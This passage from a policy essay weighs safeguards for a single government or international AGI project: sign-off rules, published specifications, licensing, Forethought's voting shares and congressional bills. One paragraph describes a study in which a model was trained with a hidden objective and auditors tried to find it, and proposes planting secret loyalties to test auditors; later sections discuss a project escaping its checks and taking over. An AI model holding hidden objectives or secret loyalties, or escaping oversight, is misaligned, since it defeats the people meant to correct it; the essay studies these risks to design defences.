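### Making the specification hard to change quietly

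A law meant to address the director's order would have to cover the specification itself. It could require several independent sign-offs to remove a protection, for example from four of the five board members and a judge who had found the new use lawful. The people signing off have to be independent in practice, because requiring three officials whom the president can dismiss at will is little safer than requiring one.

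LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress ban the government from using certain kinds of AI for a list of sensitive purposes. A president who wanted an exception would have to submit a detailed plan, including who could use the system and for what, and Congress would vote on it as ordinary legislation. LawAI compares this loosely to the Senate's power over appointments. If Congress put domestic surveillance on the list and approved no exception, the director's order would stay illegal. The proposal starts from a ban because Congress could not give one of its committees a veto. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can overturn executive decisions only by passing a law.

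High thresholds protect bad rules as well as good ones. If every change needed four votes out of five, two members could preserve a clause that favoured the president. The law could make refusals easy to add and hard to remove, but that would also apply to a refusal to investigate the president's friends.

Publishing the specification would help outsiders notice changes to it. The programme could still keep the weights secret, because reading the specification doesn't give a thief the model. If the director deleted the rule about profiles, journalists could see the deletion the next day, so he would prefer to put his exception in a classified annex. The programme could publish a digital fingerprint of the annex, a short code that reveals none of the text but changes if anybody alters a word. The public would learn only that the annex had changed, but an overseer with security clearance could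 demand to see what was different.

The director might instead leave every document unchanged and train the exception into the model, or make it secretly loyal to him. Outside testers would need extensive access to find this. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed. The objective was not loyalty to a person, and a director would have more reason than those researchers to hide his work well. Congress could require regular trials in which somebody plants a secret loyalty in a copy of the system, to measure how often testers miss it.

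A more drastic safeguard is to take most of the specification away from the programme. The programme would do only the first and most expensive stage of training, along with safety tests, and license the base model to five or more companies. Each company would then train and sell its own version. Models learn most of their rules of conduct in this later training, so the country would have several specifications but still only one frontier project. The director would have to persuade a licensee to drop the refusal.

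Licensing the base model to companies would also reduce the programme's power to charge monopoly prices or use its system for lobbying. But the companies would all share the base model's biases, and an official who could withdraw licences would have a lot of power over them. The programme would still have the base model, and could train a private version if its overseers weren't watching.

### Sharing control with other countries

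Forethought has worked out an international version in some detail, though it calls the work unfinished and doesn't plan to continue it. The main proposal, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), is for nine founding countries to build AGI together and ban frontier training anywhere else on their territory. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply.

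The United States would have 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% of the shares would go to countries that kept the project's rules, and the founders would sell the remaining 23% in stages. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including fundamental parts of the specification, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block one.

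The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* leaves out the second condition, which matters a great deal. Without it, the United States would need only another 14.7% of the votes to make major decisions, and it could get them from later members without the support of any other founder. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone.

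Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the members should be democracies with fixed votes. Leaders of democracies seldom want to become dictators, and each member would demand checks because it feared the others. One vote per person would be dangerous after AGI because a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. One vote per country would give each person in about 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of an American.

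The arrangement would also be temporary. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that came first.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) takes this idea from Intelsat, which the United States and its allies created in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes but needed another 12.5% for 14 kinds of important decision. If members could not agree on some of these within 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5%, so the European members could delay a decision but not block it forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. Permanent terms replaced the temporary ones in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

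So a dominant country has given up voting power on schedule. But the United States had expected its technical lead to shrink, and it needed other countries to accept ground stations on their soil. With AGI, its lead might grow during the five years, and it might need its partners less by the end.

Most people would have no vote, since the nine founding countries have about 760 million inhabitants, roughly 9% of the world's population. None of them is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later, although Taiwan makes many of the chips. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the project's profits, access to some of its models and a promise to respect their sovereignty.

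Forethought regrets this but doubts that the United States would accept anything broader. It argues that going from one ruler to a coalition of a hundred million people adds far more moral diversity than going from a coalition to the whole world. It also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good system, compared with 31% in the likely member countries. The survey is weak evidence about how a government would vote on an AI's specification, and people in Lagos or Delhi could reasonably reply that the system will affect them whatever their neighbours think of strong leaders or military rule.

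### Following the director's order

The order would meet very different obstacles under the three arrangements:

| | Executive control | Multi-branch board | International coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | The director, and the president if he takes an interest | Four of five board members and a judge, plus Congress if it has banned the use | The United States alone, or six of the nine founders and two-thirds of the votes if the change is major |
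| Who would know | The director's lawyers and the engineers who make the change | Also the board, the judge, the auditors and members of Congress | Also the other members' governments, if the change comes to a vote |
| Who could stop it | The president, or engineers who refuse | Two board members, the judge, or either house of Congress | Four founders, if the change is major |

Under executive control, the director could get his exception by the evening. An inspector general might discover it later, but the system would already have written the profiles.

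The multi-branch board here has broader authority than Hastings-Woodhouse's, covering the specification as well as technical safety. It would be much harder to bypass in secret. But after a bombing, its members might agree with the director. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance, within seven weeks of the September 2001 attacks, and only one senator voted against it. Although extra sign-offs are a good protection against an order that its author would be ashamed to explain, they would do little to stop one that most politicians support. A judge with a secure job might be the only person who felt free to refuse it.

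In the coalition, much would depend on whether lifting one refusal counted as changing a fundamental part of the specification. American officials could call it a detail. Forethought doesn't explain who would settle this, and if a simple majority decided, the United States would win. Even if the founders voted on the change, none of the other eight governments answers to American demonstrators, and several might want the same tool for themselves. They would have more reason to resist a change that made the system loyal to Washington, which the draft treaty is meant to prevent.

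The other founders would also have switches that could shut down the project's data centres, which would be useful if the United States tried to seize the whole project. The switches would be nearly useless in this case, because a shutdown would cut off hospitals in nine countries, and a prime minister is unlikely to do that over a list of American demonstrators.

### Who advises and who can refuse

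An ethnographer would fit best on the inspector general's staff, where the director could not dismiss her or demand her notes. She might find that analysts treat everyone who stood near a demonstration as one of its organisers, which the board could not learn from the wording of the order. A decision theorist could work for the board and check its voting rules before anyone used them. He would notice, for instance, that shares without votes could give one country a two-thirds majority. Both should advise without having a veto, since their expertise doesn't give them authority to decide whose privacy matters more.

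Public panels have a better claim to some power, because their members belong to the public that the system would monitor. Nobody elected them, so a permanent veto would be hard to justify, but they could have the power to delay changes. If a randomly chosen panel objected to removing a protection, the change would be delayed for 60 days and the board would have to reply in public. In an emergency, the change could take effect immediately but lapse after 60 days unless Congress renewed it.

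### If the programme stops obeying

Hadshar and Davidson argue that the leaders of a single project could abandon its checks once they had enough power, and all these safeguards share that weakness. In its work on world government, Forethought imagines that AGI quickly leads to superintelligence. The first project to get there automates nearly the whole economy, builds an army and disarms every rival without bloodshed. It would then hand power back to everyone else only if it chose to. Forethought also leaves open whether anyone could enforce an agreement against a member with such an advantage.

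Physical safeguards would be harder to ignore than votes. Forethought would encrypt the weights and divide the key among the founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate to unlock them. This would protect a stored copy, but a system in daily use needs unlocked weights on the machines that run it, and half of the project's computing power would be on American soil. Forethought also suspects that the United States would reject shutdown switches, so it suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

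Hastings-Woodhouse wants the programme to plan for a coup by its own members. Stopping one might take an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That plan would work only while the armed forces could act without the system. She would also have the board limit how much authority AI researchers get and how far they can speed up the programme's work. These limits look more promising, because they apply while the director still needs other people's help. But they would slow the programme, which its supporters may not accept if they think China is close behind.

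This objection is strongest if one project gains an overwhelming lead within months, because it is hard to see what written rule could then restrain its director. If rivals stayed close, the director would still face courts, soldiers and foreign governments with comparable systems.

### Several developers under one set of rules

Congress could instead leave several companies at the frontier and regulate them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for doing this, while rejecting a halt to development as neither feasible nor desirable. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

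- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models, and the government could block training, internal use or release.
- Evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much stronger model can help build its successors.
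- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Anthropic has begun to follow some of this voluntarily. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model do research on future models, and it postponed training its next model from November to January. Amodei concedes that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects could endanger everyone.

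Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September to Amodei's earlier plan, asking whether the industry should police itself at all and pointing out that Amodei's own company was winning the race. That is a good reason for Congress to write the rules without deferring to Amodei, though it doesn't make outside testing a bad idea.

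Congress has begun to consider creating a regulator with power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would each set one up in the Commerce Department. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. It is the only one with sponsors from both parties, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. The president could also veto any of the three.

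The bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, and Amodei's principles address whether a model is dangerous. They leave each company to write its own specification, and so to decide whose values its model should follow. No single body would make that choice for every model, but the surveillance could still go ahead. If one company refused to lift its model's restriction, the agency could try another, as the Pentagon did after its break with Anthropic. An official who can block models for safety reasons could also use that power to threaten a company that would not cooperate. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions so that they are not "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and a company could at least challenge a decision in court.

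Forethought is unsure that an international project would be better than well-regulated companies. In comparing the two, it raises much the same points for and against a monopoly as Hadshar and Davidson did. It has become more hesitant since first drafting the plan, partly because it now thinks commercial incentives are more likely to get the technical side of alignment solved.

Some of the safeguards don't require a merger. LawAI's ban would apply to what the government does with AI, whoever built it. If Congress banned profiles of people who are not suspects, an agency could not avoid the rule by changing suppliers.
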